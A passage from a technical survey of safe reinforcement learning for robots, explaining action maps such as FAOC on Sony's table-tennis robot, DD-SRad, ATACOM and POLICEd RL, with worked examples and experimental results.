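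In the left half of the set, the corrected map is y = (4x₁, x₂), which keeps evenly spread points evenly spread. The cut corner still causes some crowding, but density varies by a factor of 4 across the whole set instead of 25. Real policies do not spread their outputs evenly, so the correction removes only the distortion from the shapes of the sets.

An older form of the radial map, which Richter and colleagues credit to Yuan and colleagues, had no such correction and required the origin to be a feasible action. The origin is often not feasible. For example, the braking joint is not allowed to coast at 2.4 rad/s.

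### The map in Sony's table tennis robot

Ace's policy receives 157 numbers that describe the ball, the joints and the kind of shot it should play. It outputs two numbers for each of the eight joints. Every 32 milliseconds, FAOC maps each pair into the polygon of target positions and speeds that the joint can reach in time.

A target belongs to this polygon if the joint can get there without exceeding its limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk. The planner divides the 32 milliseconds into four intervals of constant jerk, which turns these limits into linear inequalities. To find β, it solves a small optimization problem that moves the target as far along the ray as possible while some permitted sequence of jerks still leads there. A second problem finds a point well inside the polygon to serve as the center. Neither problem requires writing out the polygon explicitly. The robot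 uses the linear correction, whose matrix the designer computes in advance, because it performed as well as area matching and ran faster.

The planner then computes a smooth trajectory to the target and sends the joint controller a position every millisecond. Slightly tightened limits on position and speed keep the trajectory valid between the planner's 8-millisecond steps. The trajectory must also end in a control invariant set, so that the joint has a feasible target at the next decision.

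For one joint, the map and planner together took 25 microseconds on average and 92 at most over 25,000 control cycles. With the eight joints divided among four processor cores, they took 72 microseconds on average and 466 at most, which is less than 1.5% of the time available.

The guarantee covers the planned motion of each joint separately. The policy still has to learn to keep the arm away from the table and from itself, because these constraints link the joints and are not convex. The joint controllers must also follow the planned positions closely.

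In simulation, Richter and colleagues compared FAOC with four other controllers. Three used klimits, with one number per joint setting a target position, speed or acceleration. The fourth, 2Dsoft, let the policy choose any position and speed within the joint's full range. If the joint could not reach that target in time, the planner came as close as it could while keeping the motion smooth. All five respect the joint limits, so the comparison measures how well the policy learns. With 2Dsoft, many unreachable targets lead to nearly the same motion, which brings back action aliasing.

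The researchers trained each controller five times with different random seeds. The tasks were placing the ball, adding spin and smashing, and the policy received a reward only at the end of each shot. For each metric, the researchers compared FAOC with every competitor using a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the results of two groups to see whether they differ.

With SAC, FAOC returned significantly more balls than the position, speed and 2Dsoft controllers and hit them with more topspin and speed. It had no significant advantage in backspin or placement. These tests excluded the acceleration controller because three of its five runs returned fewer than half the balls.

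With a stronger learning algorithm and larger networks, all the controllers improved and the gaps between them narrowed. FAOC was then significantly better in eight of 20 comparisons. When the policy decided only every 128 milliseconds, FAOC was better in 13 of 20. Each poor choice lasts longer at that rate, so precise control over where each movement ends matters more. No other controller was significantly better than FAOC on any metric in any of the three experiments.

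With only five runs per group, a test reaches significance only if the two groups barely overlap, so the significant advantages are probably real. The comparisons without a significant difference are less conclusive, because a small difference could easily go undetected with so few runs.

The robot's match results are a separate kind of evidence. Ace played its first recorded matches in April 2025, and the results appeared a year later in a Nature paper summarized by Nature Asia. It won three of five matches against elite players, whom heise online's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players* defines as people with more than ten years of experience who train about 20 hours a week. Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players* adds that Ace lost both matches against professionals but won one game.

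Ace's wins over professionals came after those results. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that between February and April 2026 Ace beat seven ranked professionals under official rules, including Miyuu Kihara, who was ranked 26th in the world that June. Richter and colleagues confirm that FAOC runs on the real robot. The matches also depended on Ace's cameras, ball tracking, training and mechanics, and Ace did not play them with a different action map for comparison, so only the simulations show what FAOC itself contributes.

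### Joint-rate limits on humanoids

Some feasible sets are boxes, with a separate interval for each joint, and do not need a radial map. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing*, from May 2026, deals with limits on how far each joint's position command may move in one control step. Its method, DD-SRad, computes the new command for each joint as

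a = a_prev + R · u/√(1 + u²),

where a_prev is the previous command and u the raw action. The fraction lies between −1 and 1, as tanh does. R is the joint's rate limit δ or the distance to its position limit in the direction of motion, whichever is smaller.

Suppose the previous command was 0.9, the position limit is 1 and δ is 0.4. The joint may then move to any position from 0.5 to 1. DD-SRad uses R = 0.4 for negative u and R = 0.1 for positive u. It covers the same interval as Kiemel and Kröger's rule, apart from the endpoints, which it only approaches.

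DD-SRad changes how raw actions are distributed over the interval. Rescaling sends a raw action of 0 to the midpoint, 0.75, so an untrained network tends to pull the joint away from its limit. DD-SRad sends it to 0.9 and leaves the joint where it was, which is a sensible default for a robot that has to stand still. But it also crowds samples more, because a Gaussian centered on 0 places half of them between 0.9 and 1, a fifth of the interval.

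The method's name refers to an earlier map, tested by Kasaura and colleagues, that confines the commands for all joints to a single ball. If the joints have different limits, the ball's radius can't exceed the smallest limit. For the Unitree H1 humanoid, with ten joints and limits of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.18 in normalized units, the box of feasible commands has about 93,000 times the volume of the ball. Any method that treats the joints separately avoids this loss.

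The experiments therefore include a more informative baseline, which uses the same values of R but replaces the fraction with tanh. The table compares this baseline with DD-SRad, clipping plus a penalty, and the single ball on two simulated humanoids. H1 walked on rough terrain and the smaller G1 on flat ground, with five training runs per method. Returns are means with standard deviations.

| Method | H1 return | H1 falls | G1 return | G1 falls |
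|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-SRad | 37.1 ± 2.8 | 48.7% | 5,473 ± 238 | 0.3% |
| Same values of R, tanh | 34.6 ± 3.0 | 58.7% | 5,145 ± 91 | 2.2% |
| Clipping with a penalty | 23.1 ± 1.9 | 70.2% | 5,213 ± 241 | 5.7% |
| Single ball | 0.8 ± 0.1 | 100% | 1,312 ± 344 | 91.0% |

All four methods kept every command within the rate limits. On H1, most of the improvement over clipping came from the smooth map for each joint, and replacing tanh made a difference of less than one standard deviation. On G1, the tanh version did no better than clipping, and the choice of function mattered more.

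DD-SRad also had the highest mean return on each of four simpler simulated robots, with both SAC and TD3. Under tight rate limits, its lead over the tanh version ranged from 2% for HalfCheetah with SAC to 22% for Ant, a four-legged robot, with TD3. Some of these leads are well within the variation between runs, and the paper gives no significance tests for them.

The paper attributes the advantage to gradients. For large raw actions, the slope of tanh shrinks exponentially, while the slope of DD-SRad's fraction shrinks more slowly. At u = 3, the slope is 0.010 for tanh and 0.032 for DD-SRad. But DD-SRad needs larger raw actions to get near a limit. At 99% of the available range, the slope is 0.020 for tanh but only 0.003 for DD-SRad. Slower decay therefore helps a network whose raw outputs have grown too large, but it does not generally give better gradients near the limit.

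DD-SRad also penalizes the size of the raw actions to keep them where the slopes are useful. The penalty's weight needs some tuning. On a simulated four-legged robot with tight limits, the largest weight tested made the joints use only about 20% of their allowed rate, and the smallest gave the worst return, though neither could cause a violation.

### Feasible sets with holes or separate pieces

If a robot arm can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but not through the middle, its feasible action set may consist of two separate pieces. A continuous map from a square of raw actions cannot cover both pieces without also producing infeasible actions, because its output must cross the gap between them as the raw action moves across the square.

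Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024), in *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, train a neural network to be the map and accept that some of its outputs will be infeasible. The designer only has to supply a model that tests whether an action is feasible. Before the robot learns any task, the researchers give the network evenly spread inputs z in many different states. They add noise to the resulting actions, test which are feasible and estimate how densely the outputs cover each region. They then adjust the network's weights to spread its outputs more evenly over the feasible set.

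A second network then learns the task with PPO or SAC and chooses z. Its critic learns the value of z instead of the value of the executed action. This helps when the feasible set has disconnected parts. Two actions on opposite sides of an obstacle can have neighboring values of z, so a single Gaussian over z can cover both routes early in training and later concentrate on the better one.

In one experiment, a simulated arm modeled on the seven-joint Franka Research 3 had to reach a target pose among up to 20 spherical obstacles. The simulation ignored inertia, so the feasibility model was exact. Action mapping ended training with slightly better performance and fewer violations than projection, but it did not eliminate violations. Adding a backup that kept the arm still whenever the mapped action was infeasible eliminated them and gave the best performance. The backup on its own also prevented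 violations, but the policy hardly learned at first because the backup replaced most of its actions.

The other experiment had no such backup. A simulated aircraft that could not stop had to collect targets among 30 obstacles, and the feasibility model was only approximate. Action mapping clearly outperformed projection, and a Lagrangian method failed to learn the task, but violations still occurred. Both experiments used only three training runs per method.

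Theile and colleagues state that their method gives no strict safety guarantee. The learned map produces some infeasible actions, and it tends to stay away from the boundary of the feasible set, so it can miss good feasible actions. They present the method as a way to learn faster from an imperfect model of the limits.

Normalizing flows are neural networks that are invertible by design and whose output density is easy to compute. These are two of the properties that a built-in constraint needs, but flows have to learn feasibility from examples. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* describes two such methods, FlowPG (2023) and CV-Flows (2025), as effective for feasible sets that do not change. It argues that a flow that adapts to the previous command at every step would be too slow for control at 50 Hz. A flow is also a continuous map, so if it covers two separate feasible regions,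 it must send some raw actions into the gap between them. Guaranteeing feasibility then requires a further check on its output.

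## Actions that move along the constraint surface

ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", calculates the directions in which the robot can move without breaking a limit, and the policy chooses how far to go in each direction. The calculation requires a formula for each limit, the formula's derivatives and a model of how commands move the robot. Unlike interval rescaling and the radial map, ATACOM doesn't have to find the edge of the feasible action set in every state.

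*Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Tateo and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method and tested it in simulation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) reformulated it, proved conditions under which it is safe, and used it while a real robot arm learned air hockey.

### From a limit to a surface

Suppose the robot's state s has to satisfy k(s) ≤ 0. ATACOM adds a slack variable μ, which cannot be negative and measures the remaining distance to the limit. The inequality then becomes an equation:

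c(s, μ) = k(s) + μ = 0.

All the pairs (s, μ) that solve this equation form the constraint manifold. If a robot moves in a plane and has to stay outside a round obstacle, the manifold is a cone-shaped sheet that touches the plane at the obstacle's edge and rises with distance from the obstacle. Every point on the sheet lies above a safe position, so a robot that stays on the sheet is safe.

The tangent space at a point is the flat surface that touches the sheet there. It contains the combined velocities of s and μ that keep c at zero. If the robot moves toward the obstacle, for example, the slack has to shrink at the same rate.

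This alone would not stop the robot at the edge, because the slack could continue to shrink past zero. ATACOM therefore gives the slack its own equation of motion,

μ̇ = α(μ) u_μ,

where u_μ is a bounded artificial command and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer μ is to zero, the more slowly it can change. It can shrink exponentially at most, so it never reaches zero in finite time.

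### The three terms of the controller

ATACOM assumes that the robot is control-affine, which means that its motion depends linearly on the command:

ṡ = f(s) + G(s) u_s.

Here u_s is the command to the robot, G(s) describes its effect, and f(s) is the motion that would occur without it. Let J_k be the matrix of derivatives of the limits and A the diagonal matrix of the values α(μ). The augmented state stays on the manifold if

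ψ + J_u [u_s ; u_μ] = 0, with ψ = J_k f and J_u = [J_k G, A].

The controller solves this equation and adds a correction for errors:

[u_s ; u_μ] = −J_u⁺ψ − λJ_u⁺c + B_u u.

The policy supplies the raw action u. J_u⁺, the pseudoinverse of J_u, gives the smallest command that produces a desired change. The columns of B_u are unit vectors that satisfy J_u B_u = 0. B_u has one column for each of the robot's control inputs, so u has as many entries as an ordinary command.

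A robot moving along a line illustrates what each term does. Its position s must satisfy s ≤ 0, and the policy controls its velocity. With α(μ) = μ, J_u = [1, μ], where μ is the distance to the limit.

The last term, B_u u, is the tangential term. With the sign chosen so that a positive u moves the robot toward the limit, B_u is [μ ; −1]/√(1 + μ²), and the robot receives the velocity

u_s = μu / √(1 + μ²).

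The robot receives 0.71 of the policy's action at distance 1 from the limit, 0.10 at distance 0.1, and none at the limit. If the policy constantly outputs u = 1, the robot takes about 2.3 seconds to get from distance 0.1 to 0.01 and another 2.3 seconds to get to 0.001.

The drift compensation term, −J_u⁺ψ, corrects for changes that the policy did not cause. If the limit is a wall that approaches at speed w, this term makes the robot retreat at w/(1 + μ²), which is half the wall's speed at distance 1 and 99% of it at distance 0.1. The term would also make the robot follow a wall that moves away, so Liu and colleagues set ψ to zero whenever it is negative.

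The contraction term, −λJ_u⁺c, is zero while the robot is safe, because the controller sets μ = −k(s), which makes c zero. If the robot is 0.05 past the limit, μ stays at zero because it cannot be negative, so c is 0.05 and the term pushes the robot back at a speed of 0.05λ.

In two dimensions, the tangential term lets a robot near a straight wall slide along it. The term shrinks the part of the velocity that points toward or away from the wall and leaves the part along the wall unchanged.

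### Scaling instead of clipping

ATACOM's tangential term scales actions, whereas the CBF filter described earlier clips them. For the robot on a line, a filter with λ = 1 requires u_s ≤ μ. At distance 0.1, it changes every action above 0.1 to 0.1 and leaves the rest unchanged, which causes action aliasing. At the same distance, ATACOM multiplies every action by 0.10, so raw actions of 0.5 and 1 become velocities of 0.05 and 0.10, and the learner can still distinguish them.

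The same multiplication also shrinks actions that need no correction. A raw action of −1, which would move the robot away from the limit at full speed, becomes −0.10. Every output is feasible in the ideal model, but the policy cannot produce some feasible actions.

The choice of α determines how far from the limit this effect begins. Liu and colleagues compared a linear function, α(μ) = βμ, with an exponential one, α(μ) = exp(βμ) − 1. The table shows, for four of the settings they tested, the share of the action that reaches the robot on a line.

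| Distance to the limit | Linear, β = 0.3 | Linear, β = 1 | Exponential, β = 3 | Exponential, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SAC policies were trained to steer a simulated point robot around a fixed obstacle, with 25 runs for each setting. The robot never hit the obstacle during training. It learned to reach its target in time with every setting except the linear function with β = 0.3, which slows the robot even far from any limit. Steeper functions gave higher rewards.

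Steep functions require a faster controller because the guarantee assumes continuous time. With the linear function, an action u held for a control step of Δt reduces a small distance μ by a fraction of about βuΔt. If this fraction exceeds 1, the robot crosses the limit within that step.

During training, the learning algorithm stores the raw action u with the resulting motion and reward. The controller is therefore part of the environment to the learner, so any standard algorithm works without a density correction.

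### What the safety theorem requires

Liu and colleagues prove that a robot that starts on the constraint manifold stays on it, and that one that starts slightly off it converges to it. The proof follows the size of the error, V = ½‖c‖². In the controller's formula, the first term cancels the drift ψ and the last term has no effect on c, which leaves

ċ = −λc.

A violation therefore shrinks by 63% every 1/λ seconds. The result also holds for a stochastic policy that draws a new u at each step, provided that the steps do not become arbitrarily short. It depends on these assumptions:

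- The designer knows the control-affine model, and the states of interest form a closed, bounded region that the robot does not leave.
- Each limit is a differentiable function of the state, and some safe state exists.
- Where several limits are active at once, the commands can influence each of them independently. This requires at least as many control inputs as active limits.
- The motors are strong enough to carry out a command that solves the controller's equation.

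The theorem also requires the robot to start in a region around the manifold that excludes points where the contraction term gives no direction to move. For example, suppose the robot has to stay out of the zone between −1 and 1 on a line, so that k(s) = 1 − s². If it starts at 0, in the middle of the forbidden zone, the derivative of k is zero and the contraction term gives it no direction out.

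The condition on independent influence fails immediately for a position limit on a robot that the policy controls by acceleration. Acceleration changes the speed at once but the position only later, so J_k G is zero. Liu and colleagues replace the limit with one that also includes the speed,

ζ(k(s)) + k̇(s) ≤ 0,

where ζ is an increasing function with ζ(0) = 0. For the joint from the earlier sections, at distance d from its end stop and with speed v toward it, a linear ζ gives v ≤ κd, where κ is the slope of ζ.

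The condition on motor strength limits κ, because a joint that follows this boundary has to brake at κv. With a top speed of 2.62 rad/s and maximum braking of 10 rad/s², κ can be at most 3.8 per second. At 0.3 rad from the stop, the joint is then limited to 1.15 rad/s, although it could still stop in time from 2.449 rad/s. ATACOM does not find a suitable κ by itself, and Liu and colleagues describe designing constraints that respect actuator limits as an open problem.

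They also extend the theorem to imperfect models. Let the real velocity of the state differ from the model's by at most ω, and let η be an upper bound on the size of J_k. The robot then converges to a band around the manifold in which the violation is at most

ηω/λ.

If k measures distance, η is 1. With a velocity error of 0.1 m/s and λ = 10 per second, the long-run violation is then at most 1 cm. This bound has the same form as the one for the CBF filter on the humanoid. A larger λ makes this bound smaller but requires stronger and more frequent corrections. The contraction term overshoots if λΔt is greater than 1, where Δt is the control step.

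### Why the directions can jump

Many sets of columns satisfy J_u B_u = 0, and standard numerical methods may switch from one to another between neighboring states. The same network output could then move the robot left in one state and right in the next, which would make learning very difficult. Liu and colleagues therefore rotate the columns to match the robot's original control directions as closely as possible. The directions then change gradually near a limit.

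This remedy can fail for equality constraints, such as a requirement that a tool stay on a surface. An equality constraint has no slack variable, and the robot can move only along the surface. On a circle, the direction closest to "right" is well defined at the top and bottom. At the far left and far right, the circle runs vertically, so no direction along it points right, and the chosen direction switches between clockwise and counterclockwise as the robot passes these points. A rule such as "always counterclockwise" solves the problem for a circle.

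Suppose the constraint surface is a sphere and each policy output controls motion along one direction on it. By the hairy ball theorem, any continuous field of directions along a sphere's surface must be zero somewhere, and at that point the corresponding output would have no effect. A rule that keeps every direction nonzero must make the directions change abruptly somewhere on the sphere.

A flat table causes no such difficulty. In the 2021 paper, Liu and colleagues used an equality constraint to keep a simulated arm's mallet on an air hockey table while the arm learned to strike the puck. The constraint removed one dimension from the search, because the policy no longer had to learn the right height.

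### Moving obstacles

Moving obstacles test the drift term, since the robot has to know how fast they approach. Liu and colleagues simulated a robot moving in two dimensions. A simple hand-written controller always steered it toward the target, and ATACOM corrected the controller's velocities. Each setting had 1,000 episodes, and an episode counted as a success if the robot reached the target in time without a collision.

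The table compares success rates with ten obstacles moving in circles when the robot knew their exact velocities, estimated them from noisy positions, or assumed that the obstacles stood still.

| Top speed of the obstacles | Exact velocities | Estimated velocities | Assumed zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the robot's | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| Equal to the robot's | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| 1.5 times the robot's | 87% | 58% | 24% |

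Even when it knew the obstacles' exact velocities, the robot failed in some episodes because the theorem's assumptions did not hold. It could not retreat fast enough from a faster obstacle. Several obstacles could also close in on it at once and leave it no safe command. When there were only two obstacles and it knew their velocities, it succeeded in at least 98% of episodes at every speed.

ATACOM looks only at the current rate of change of each limit, so it does not prevent the robot from entering a gap that is about to close. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses this with a feasibility value function. It is the expected discounted sum of all future violations,

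V(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ max(k(sₜ), 0) ],

under the current policy. The value is positive in a gap that is about to close, even though the robot does not violate any limit yet. ATACOM can use V in place of k, with a small threshold for estimation errors.

This extension also needs no formula for the limits, because a network learns V from experience. However, the robot has to violate limits while the network learns, and the theorem then applies to the learned function instead of the real limits.

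### A quadrotor and a CBF filter

Liu and colleagues compared ATACOM with a CBF filter on a simulated Crazyflie quadrotor that followed a target along a figure eight between walls. The filter solved a quadratic program at each step, while ATACOM needs only matrix operations. ATACOM produced more safe episodes during training than the filter and handled random disturbances better.

They attribute the difference to when each method acts. ATACOM changes the action gradually as the drone approaches a wall, whereas the quadratic program changes it only when it breaks the condition. Acting earlier leaves ATACOM more room for disturbances. A CBF filter with a smaller λ would also slow the drone earlier, so the result partly depends on the settings of the two methods.

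ATACOM shortened a five-hour training run by only seven minutes, because neural network updates took up most of the time. When no feasible command exists, ATACOM still returns the command that comes closest to solving its equation, while a standard quadratic program returns nothing. This keeps the robot under control but does not make the command safe.

### Air hockey in simulation

In early experiments on air hockey, which combines fast motion with many limits, Liu and colleagues compared ATACOM with the learned safety layer of Dalal and colleagues on a simulated arm with three joints. ATACOM learned a better policy with smaller violations. The safety layer failed to capture the limits on joint speed. But ATACOM had an advantage because it used a perfect model of the arm, while the safety layer had to learn the constraints from random motion.

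A simulated KUKA arm with seven joints learned to hit a puck when its controller recalculated corrections at intervals of 4 milliseconds or less. At 20 milliseconds, the corrections for accumulated errors dominated the motion and the arm learned poorly.

In the 2024 experiments, the policy set a target speed for each of the KUKA arm's seven joints 50 times a second, and a separate controller turned these speeds into torques. Of the 21 limits, 14 kept the joints within their ranges. The other seven kept the mallet at the right height and within the table's edges, and kept two parts of the arm clear of the table.

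Liu and colleagues then gave ATACOM wrong values for the joints' top speed, ranging from 50% to 150% of the true one. They trained five SAC policies for each value, with 3 million steps per run. Higher values led to faster shots and more goals, but generally also to more violations.

The violations occur because the low-level controller caps each joint's speed at what the arm can reach, which can change the direction of the whole motion. Suppose the mallet's height changes at the rate v₁ − 2v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of two joints. The command (1.5, 0.75) keeps the height constant. If the real limit is 1, the joints move at (1, 0.75), and the mallet sinks at a speed of 0.5. If the assumed limit is below the real one, the arm can carry out every command but is slower than it could be.

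With the correct top speed, the violation rate was 0.1%. Liu and colleagues attribute these violations mainly to the policy's rate of 50 decisions a second and to small tracking errors in the low-level controller.

### Learning on a real table

The best evidence for ATACOM comes from training on a real arm, where exploration could have caused damage. A policy trained in simulation scored with 87% of its shots in simulation but only 12% on the real table. The arm could still hit the puck hard, but scoring requires a precise direction, and the simulator did not exactly reproduce the tracking errors or the puck's motion.

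Liu and colleagues estimated that training from scratch on the real robot would take more than 100 hours, so they continued from the policy trained in simulation. For the first 100 episodes, the robot played with this policy while only the critic learned, because the critic from the simulation made large errors on real data and would have ruined the policy. The policy and the critic then learned together for 3,000 episodes, which took about 24 hours. After each shot, a second robot arm put the puck back with a vacuum gripper.

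Every 500 episodes, the researchers tested the policy on 100 shots from different parts of the table. The first test gave a worse result than the original policy, because the critic was still adjusting to the real table. The final test gave these results:

| Controller | Goals | Average puck speed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from simulation | 12% | 0.97 m/s |
| Policy after 3,000 real episodes | 71% | 0.97 m/s |
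| Planning-based controller | 30% | 1.23 m/s |

With 100 shots per test, the improvement from 12% to 71% is far too large to be due to chance, although it comes from one robot and apparently one training run. The comparison with the planning-based controller is less direct, because that controller's objective was maximum speed, while the learned policy's was mainly to score goals. Uneven airflow also made the puck drift more on the right side of the table. The policy learned to compensate for this, but the planner did not adapt.

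The largest violation in the tests was close to zero. Small violations are consistent with the theorem for imperfect models, which bounds their size but does not rule them out. The real arm's tracking errors were large enough to spoil most of the original policy's shots, so this was a stronger test than a simulation with a perfect model. No people or other moving machines were near the arm, so the results provide little evidence about limits that depend on their motion.

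### Slowing only the approach

ATACOM shrinks actions near a limit whether they approach it or move away. On a line, a robot that uses the action u = −1 to move away from the limit needs about 2.3 seconds to increase its distance from 0.01 to 0.1. A policy that explores near a limit can therefore spend a long time there and collect little useful experience.

Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published a version in July 2026 that removes this restriction. Before it calculates the tangent directions, the controller checks how the raw action would change each limit's value:

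ċᵢ = (J_k G u)ᵢ.

If the value would fall, the action moves the robot away from that limit, and the controller ignores the limit for this step. It does this by setting α(μ) for the limit to a very large number, as if the limit were far away. At distance 0.1, a raw action of 1 still becomes 0.10, but an action of −1 now reaches the robot unchanged. The robot can now move back from a distance of 0.01 to 0.1 in 0.09 seconds.

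Magliano and colleagues state that this version keeps the original safety guarantee if the model is perfect, the controller compensates for drift first, and the tangent directions do not reverse the meaning of an action. This is clear for a single limit, since the controller does not change actions that approach it.

Where two limits meet at a sharp corner, the controller seems to need a second check. Suppose a robot moving in a plane must satisfy x ≤ 0 and −0.8x + 0.6y ≤ 0, which leaves a wedge of about 37 degrees. Near the tip, the policy outputs the velocity (1, 0.5). This would lower the left side of the second limit at a rate of 0.5, so the controller ignores that limit. The first limit then removes nearly all motion in x, leaving a velocity of about (0, 0.5). This raises the left side of the second limit at a rate of 0.3 and takes the robot across it. Checking the limits again with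 the corrected velocity would catch the error.

Magliano and colleagues trained each method 15 times on each of three simulated tasks: air hockey with the KUKA arm, air hockey with a three-joint arm, and a quadrotor that follows a target around a large cylinder. The directional version learned faster than the original on all three tasks and generally reached a better final policy. With the KUKA arm, it produced faster and more accurate shots. The paper shows these gains as learning curves and gives no percentages.

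Violations stayed close to zero with both versions. The directional version had more early in training, when its freer motion brought the robot to the limits more often. Later, it usually had no more than the original. On the KUKA arm, faster motion caused some small violations because the model left out the torques and the low-level controller.

An SAC policy without constraints performed better than the constrained policy on the quadrotor task and on the three-joint arm with acceleration control, but it still violated the limits after training. It failed to learn the full KUKA task at all, while adding the constraints made that task learnable.

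The directional version is also less sensitive to β. In the original, a small β gives a wide safety margin but slows the robot in both directions, while the directional version still performed well at smaller values of β. When a network learned the limits from data, the directional version sped up learning with speed control of the three-joint arm but had no clear effect with acceleration control.

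### A harder test on four legs

Before this paper, Magliano (2025) had tested the idea on a walking robot, whose motion matches its commands much less closely than an arm's does. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Quadruped Robot Locomotion* describes training a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, with a limit on how low its body could sink. Under an unconstrained policy, the robot walks with its body about 22 cm above the ground.

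With a minimum height of 5 cm, the robot got stuck at the limit under the original ATACOM. The limit kept the robot from falling, so it learned to rest there. Standing up was difficult because the controller also shrank upward motion. Almost 70% of the violations were smaller than 2 cm, which shows that the robot stayed right at the limit. With directional constraints, the robot stood up and learned to walk about as well as it did without constraints.

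With the minimum height set to 15 cm, directional constraints no longer kept the robot above the limit. It spent nearly 90% of the time below the limit and dropped up to 10 cm under it. Magliano suggests that the policy used the contraction term to support the robot against gravity, and that the robot walked in the region where that term pushed it up.

Magliano then strengthened the contraction term with a running average of recent violations, so that repeated violations led to a stronger push. This reduced the time below the limit to about 25%, roughly the same as under the unconstrained policy. The stronger push can also destabilize the robot, and its settings need tuning for each limit.

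Magliano attributes some of the violations to the delay between commands and motion. ATACOM computed safe joint speeds, but the low-level controller needed time to reach them, and in the meantime the legs moved at speeds that ATACOM had not computed. Because of this delay, the tangent directions, which accurately describe the requested motion, only approximate the actual motion. The robot also started each episode off balance.

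Some of the limits still helped with training. With a minimum height of 25 cm, close to the normal walking height, the speed-controlled robot learned faster and more consistently than it did without limits. It still learned more slowly and reached a lower reward than a standard unconstrained policy that commands joint positions instead of speeds.

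## Fixing the shape of the network near a forbidden region

Interval rescaling, the radial map and ATACOM all need a model of how commands move the robot. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) replaces the model with tests on a simulator or the robot itself. The method forces the policy to be affine (a linear function of the state plus a constant) in a strip of states in front of the limit, called the buffer. If the policy moves the robot away from the limit at every corner of the buffer, with some margin, the robot cannot cross the buffer anywhere.

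The affine shape holds for any network weights, but the policy has to learn to move away from the limit. The method therefore only partly satisfies the earlier definition of a built-in constraint, and an untrained policy may violate the limit. Its advantage over a penalty is that the designer can use a finite test to determine when training has succeeded.

### Making a network affine on a region

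The affine region comes from *POLICE* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2022), a general algorithm for neural networks with ReLU or similar activations. A ReLU neuron computes max(0, wx + b), which has two straight pieces that meet where wx + b = 0. The whole network is therefore made up of affine pieces, and it bends only where a neuron switches on or off. To make the network affine on a region, POLICE moves all these switching points outside it.

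POLICE only has to check the region's corners. Each neuron's wx + b is affine, so if it has the same sign at every corner of a convex region, it has that sign throughout. The method passes the corners through the network one layer at a time. If a neuron's sign differs between corners, POLICE shifts the bias b just far enough that every corner gets the sign most of them already had.

If the region runs from 0.97 to 1 and a neuron has wx + b = 10x − 9.9, this expression is −0.2 at 0.97 and 0.1 at 1, so the neuron bends inside the region, at 0.99. With one end of each sign, POLICE breaks the tie in favor of the positive sign and adds 0.2 to the bias. The values become 0 and 0.3, and the bend moves to 0.97, the edge of the region. The next layer then receives an affine input on the region, and the same step keeps that layer's output affine.

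The algorithm recalculates the shifts at every training step, and gradient-based learning works without changes. In Balestriero and LeCun's timing tests, the recalculation made a training step 1.4 to 6.6 times slower. After training, the designer permanently adds the final shifts to the biases, and the network runs as fast as any other of its size.

### Why the corners are enough

The limit has the form Cs ≤ L, where s is the state and C is a row of fixed numbers. The buffer contains the states in which Cs lies between L − r and L. Its width r must be at least the largest increase in Cs that one control step can cause, or the robot could jump over it. Bouvier and colleagues estimate this increase from sampled steps.

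Let F(s, a) be the rate at which Cs changes when the robot takes action a in state s. The designer can measure F but has no formula for it. Suppose that some affine function ℓ(s, a) = g·s + h·a + k approximates it with an error of at most ε:

|F(s, a) − ℓ(s, a)| ≤ ε for all states in the buffer and all allowed actions.

The test is that the policy μ must satisfy

F(v, μ(v)) ≤ −2ε at every corner v of the buffer.

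The proof has three steps:

1. At each corner, ℓ differs from F by at most ε, so ℓ(v, μ(v)) ≤ −ε.
2. Because μ is affine in the buffer, ℓ(s, μ(s)) is an affine function of s. Every state in the buffer is a weighted average of the corners, so the value of ℓ there is the same weighted average of the corner values. It is therefore also at most −ε.
3. F differs from ℓ by at most ε, so F(s, μ(s)) ≤ −ε + ε = 0 throughout the buffer.

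The robot cannot cross the buffer without increasing Cs somewhere inside it, which step 3 rules out. The designer needs a value for ε but does not need to know g, h or k.

If a joint's only state variable is its position x, its buffer has two corners. Suppose x must stay below 1 rad and the policy commands a speed between −1 and 1 rad/s every 0.02 seconds. The joint moves at the commanded speed plus an unknown drift of up to 0.1 rad/s in either direction. It can advance at most 0.022 rad per step, so a buffer from 0.97 to 1 rad is wide enough that the joint can't cross it in one step. If ℓ is the commanded speed, ε is 0.1, so the measured speed at both corners must be −0.2 rad/s or less.

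Suppose the drift is −0.1 at both corners and +0.1 halfway between them. A policy that commands −0.1 at 0.97 rad and −0.3 at 1 rad produces speeds of −0.2 and −0.4, so it passes the test at the corners. Halfway, it commands −0.2, and the joint moves away from the stop at 0.1 rad/s. An ordinary network could pass the same test and still command full speed toward the stop between the corners.

The example also shows why the threshold is −2ε rather than −ε. If the policy commanded 0 at both corners, the measured speeds there would be −0.1, but halfway between them the drift would carry the joint at 0.1 rad/s toward the stop.

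The guarantee reduces the usable working space. A policy that passes the test never moves toward the forbidden region while inside the buffer, so the joint in the example effectively loses the last 0.03 rad of its range.

### Training until every corner passes

Bouvier and colleagues trained their pendulum policy in two alternating phases. The first is ordinary reinforcement learning, with some episodes starting inside the buffer. Once the reward is high enough, the second phase runs the robot for one step from each corner of the buffer and adds only the failures to the training data, with a negative reward. Each phase tends to undo some of the other's progress. Training ends when the reward is high and every corner passes, but this may never happen.

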